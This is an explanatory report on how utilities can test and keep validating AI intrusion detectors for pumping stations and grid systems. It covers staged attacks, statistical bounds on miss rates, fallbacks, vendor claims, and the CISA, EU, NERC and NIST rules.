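*With both pumps in service, the detector at the east pumping station raises an alarm within ten minutes of an unauthorised change to the controller in at least 90% of cases, and raises no more than one false alarm a week.*

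Evidence for this claim may not apply to a station with a different controller, or to the same station while one pump is away for repair. It also wouldn't justify letting software act on the alarm. That needs a separate claim about how often the software would act wrongly and how much harm its mistakes would cause.

### From recordings to staged attacks

The easiest test uses recordings the utility already has. Engineers train the detector on readings from January to September, fix the alarm threshold, and run it on October to December. They should not split the year at random, because that would put nearly identical readings in both the training and test sets. The detector should also receive only the information that was available at the time, as in the point-in-time tests of EPSS. If someone added the contractor's modem to the asset register after an incident, the test should use the earlier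 register. A developer who tries 20 settings on the October to December data and reports the best one has in effect trained on that data, so the utility should withhold some recent months from the developer.

Old recordings can't show whether the detector works with the utility's equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, recommends that operators start on infrastructure designed for testing, move to more realistic systems outside production with real hardware connected, and only then move to the live plant.

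The utility can begin testing on the live plant with shadow running, in which the detector receives live data but its alarms trigger no action. Engineers investigate every alarm and record its cause, which gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the detector raises 12 false alarms in 26 weeks, and they occur independently, the 95% upper bound on the long-run rate is about 0.75 a week, which is within a budget of one a week. Shadow running also exposes practical faults, such as a radio link that delivers readings ten minutes late. But a trial from March to May does not cover peak summer demand, and a trial during which no attacks occur gives no information about how often the detector misses them.

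The utility has to stage attacks to measure how many the system misses. A tester could log in to the controller from an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m., change the password and then restore it, while an engineer stands by at the station and the pumps are under local control. The tester should falsify tank levels only on a test rig or in a copy of the live data, where they can't affect the water supply. Testing on the rig alone is not enough, since some of Blakely's detectors caught far less on a real plant than on a simulator.

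Someone other than the vendor should choose the attacks used to test the detector, and at least one tester should know how it works and try to evade it. The test should continue until the on-call engineer answers the phone, because a correct alarm is useless if it goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.

### Comparing the detector with simpler alternatives

Suppose detector A catches 28 of 30 staged attacks and raises 40 false alarms a week, while detector B catches 24 and raises four. If staff can investigate only five false alarms a week, they could not use A at that setting. Engineers should raise A's threshold, using only normal data, until it also stays within five false alarms a week, and then recount the staged attacks it catches, which might fall to 19.

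The utility can use the same staged attacks to help decide whether it needs AI at all. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a more complex one. Here the established capability might be a fixed rule that raises an alarm at any controller login outside the maintenance calendar. The table shows invented results for 30 attacks, with both methods within the false-alarm budget.

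| | Rule catches the attack | Rule misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector catches the attack | 21 | 5 |
| Detector misses it | 1 | 3 |

The detector caught 26 attacks and the rule 22, but they differed on only six, of which the detector caught five. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the detector would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the result is weak evidence for an expensive purchase. Using both would have caught 27 attacks, but it would also have combined their false alarms.

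The utility should also test two groups of staff on the attacks, one working with the AI and one without it. Automation bias can make people using an AI miss attacks they would have caught unaided, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

If the detector gives probabilities, engineers can also check its calibration, such as whether about 20% of the alerts rated at 20% turn out to be real, but this takes many alerts. Even a well-calibrated detector could, by chance, have anywhere from 12 to 28 real alerts among 100 rated at 20%. A small utility might wait decades for 100 alerts rated at 90%. Its supplier could pool alerts from many customers, but probabilities that are right on average across those customers can be much too high at a site that intruders seldom attack. Until the utility has better evidence, it should not let software isolate machines just because an alert is rated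 above 90%.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the detector catches all 30 staged attacks. If its true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
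|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A system that catches every attack in 30 tests could still miss nearly one attack in ten, based on the upper 95% confidence bound for its miss rate. With no misses in 30 or more tests, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. One miss in 30 raises it to about 15%. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 tests with no misses, or 473 with one.

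Few utilities could stage 300 attacks on a pumping station. Software could replay altered recordings hundreds of times, but similar tests are not independent. Suppose the 30 tests consist of three attack methods, each repeated ten times, and the detector either always catches a method or never does. The 30 tests then count as only three, for which the upper bound is 63%. The utility would learn more from 30 tests that differ in the attack method, the entry point, the station and the state of the plant.

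Even 300 varied tests apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Suppose the miss rate for those is 1%, but a fifth of next year's attacks use a new method that the detector misses 60% of the time. The overall miss rate will be:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%

Intruders who learn which methods the detector misses will use them more often, which makes the result worse.

The evidence a utility needs depends on what it gives up by relying on the detector. If the detector only opens extra tickets and every existing alarm stays in place, 30 tests without a miss, which put an upper bound of about 10% on the miss rate, may be enough, since catching most attacks improves on what the utility has now. If the utility plans to stop night-time checks, 30 tests are too few, because a miss can leave it with less protection than before. Software that disconnects modems automatically needs equally strong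 evidence about its false-alarm rate.

### Keeping the evidence current

A detector that passed its tests in March may be unreliable by November if engineers have replaced a pump. One sign of this is a change in the number of alarms. If false alarms occur independently and average one a week, five or more in a single week should happen by chance only about once in five years, so five is a reasonable threshold for investigating. Four weeks without an alarm would have less than a 2% chance, and may mean that a sensor feed has stopped.

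A utility can't tell from alarm counts that the detector has begun to miss attacks. To check, it could stage one attack a month, and a larger set after any change to the plant, the network, the model or the threshold. If the system uses a language model on the vendor's servers, the vendor could replace the model without warning, and the old test results would no longer apply. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes.

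Engineers can also keep recordings of staged attacks and replay them within hours of an update. They should withhold some recordings from the vendor, so that nobody can tune the detector to pass those tests, and make new ones when the plant no longer resembles the recordings.

Logs help staff find out why a system failed. CISA and its partners recommend recording timestamped inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. The logs should also include the model version and the threshold. Without a log, the utility might never learn whether the detector missed an intruder or raised an alarm that somebody dismissed.

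The utility also needs a fallback, and has to practise using it. If an AI normally closes 3,000 alerts a day, staff could not do that work by hand. A realistic fallback might be a few fixed rules that select the 30 or so alerts involving controllers. Switching the AI off for one shift each quarter would show how many staged attacks the staff catch with those rules.

The utility should name a person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can withdraw the system and switch to the fallback without consulting the vendor. Written triggers, such as a missed attack on a controller or two weeks of false alarms at twice the agreed limit, make the decision easier. The person may withdraw only part of the system, for example by canceling the software's permission to disconnect modems but leaving its alarms running.

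### Vendor claims

Suppose a vendor says that its product protected 400 sites for a year without missing an attack. Only the attacked sites provide evidence about its miss rate. If there were five attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 45%. The true number of attacks may also be higher, because a site with an undetected intruder looks the same in the vendor's records as a site with no intruder.

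A buyer should also ask what a published detection rate measures and when the vendor chose the threshold. Results from every comparable customer are better evidence than one success story, and results from an electricity company may not apply to a water utility.

CISA and its partners list further demands for the contract. The vendor should disclose what AI its product contains and where the models run, and should warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should be able to turn AI features on or off. It should also ask whether the product can run on site, without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

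Control over individual features matters because a utility can acquire AI without choosing to. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed Australian infrastructure operators and identified unassessed AI features embedded in other products as a risk. An update that adds such a feature to the SCADA software is a reason to retest, even if the previous version passed.

### Many utilities with the same blind spot

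Evidence from one site also can't show what happens when many utilities buy the same product. Suppose 50 utilities each use a detector with a 5% chance of missing a particular new attack. If the detectors fail independently, an average of 2.5 utilities will miss the attack, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in 1,000. If all 50 use the same model and it fails the same way everywhere, the average is still 2.5, but there is a 5% chance that all 50 miss the attack. This should worry a regulator or national government more than any single utility, because neighbouring utilities could no longer lend each other crews.

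A faulty update can disable many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Buying from different vendors gives less protection than it seems to if their products use the same language model or cloud service. A small town may not be able to afford a second supplier, but it can still keep a simple tank-level alarm that works without a connection to any vendor.

Governments don't yet have a clear picture of how far this dependence extends. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK government's AI Security Institute to develop a way to monitor it. The project covers energy and water in detail, with additional analysis of food and telecommunications. Its framework will separate how much an organisation uses AI, what could make that use fragile (such as vendor concentration or loss of staff skills), and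 how well prepared the organisation is. The project page lists methods, including interviews, surveys and workshops, but gives no findings or indicator values that an operator could use.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

In their guidance, CISA and its partners are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that a model can produce plausible but false information. Under this advice, a language model could still summarise alerts for the utility's analysts, but it should not be used to decide whether the pumps can safely stop.

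The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI of any kind actively controls OT without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI updates control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

They also tell operators to learn under what conditions a system fails, and to compare its false positives with the base rate of true positives. This comparison gave the hypothetical detector in the first section a precision of 1.7%. If a system's performance falls below set thresholds, the operator should return to non-AI systems. Incident response plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

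This advice is sound, but the operator still has to choose the numbers. The guidance includes a fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example requires only that false alarms be "rare", and it gives no number of tests or acceptable miss rate. A single figure is unlikely to suit every plant, but an operator that copies the example without adding its own limits will have no basis for rejecting a poor system.

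The agencies also expect human oversight to catch AI errors, which is another reason to test the reviewers as well as the software. The guidance is voluntary.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems must manage the systems' risks, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

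Many of the tools described here would probably fall outside this category. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. An intrusion detector that only warns the SOC would therefore probably be exempt. A model that looks for intruders and also keeps water pressure within safe limits might not be, because its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity. The exemption depends on the tool's purpose, so it isn't evidence that the tool works.

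In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes power grid reliability standards, which become mandatory once the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a standard for monitoring traffic inside the protected networks of important grid systems. Earlier rules concentrated on the network's outer boundary, which left a gap if an intruder got past it or a trusted vendor introduced a threat. Under the new standard, operators will have to detect and evaluate unusual activity, keep the related data, and protect it from deletion or alteration.

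FERC also ordered an extension to systems outside the boundary that control access to it, such as firewalls and the servers that manage door badges. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the regulator approved the extended version on 10 August 2026, and the American Public Power Association also reports the approval. Dragos gives these dates:

| From | What grid operators must monitor |
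|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Networks of high- and medium-impact systems at control centres, under CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems associated with those centres, as CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Remaining medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems associated with those remaining systems |

The standard does not require AI. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), which explains a draft of the extended version, leaves the detection method to each operator. It lists configuration settings and records of detected anomalies among the possible evidence of compliance. The draft requirements set no minimum detection rate or maximum number of false alarms, so an operator could comply with a detector that misses most attacks.

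The standard also does not push operators towards automatic blocking. NERC explains that CIP-015-1 does not require prevention, that such monitoring usually only detects threats, and that many products are passive to avoid disturbing the plant.

These rules don't cover low-impact grid systems or water utilities. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the OT environments it assessed. The company sells such monitoring, and its clients may not be typical. But if the figure is roughly right, many operators will have to install basic monitoring before they can test an AI on the data it collects.

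### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST is preparing voluntary guidance that may come closer to the kind of testing described here. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would apply NIST's general AI risk management framework to these sectors. Its examples include AI agents that respond to cyber incidents within tested guardrails, and plant-monitoring systems that watch for conditions in which they haven't been verified. The second example would suit the claim about the east pumping station, which holds only while both pumps are in service. The note describes what the profile will cover and asks for contributions, but it doesn't yet contain tests that an operator could apply. The general framework is also under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

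A separate NIST profile covers AI and cybersecurity in organisations of all kinds. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the profile's first draft as non-binding, but suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. An operator that ignores this voluntary advice might then have to justify its choice after an incident. NIST had renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile by the time it held working sessions on it in April and May 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

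MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its advice on handling incidents. The revision may cover harm caused by malfunctioning AI systems as well as attacks on those systems. Participants in a NIST workshop wanted responsibilities clearly divided between vendors and their customers, and access to useful evidence after an incident. For now, an operator has to settle both in its contracts before connecting the system to the plant.
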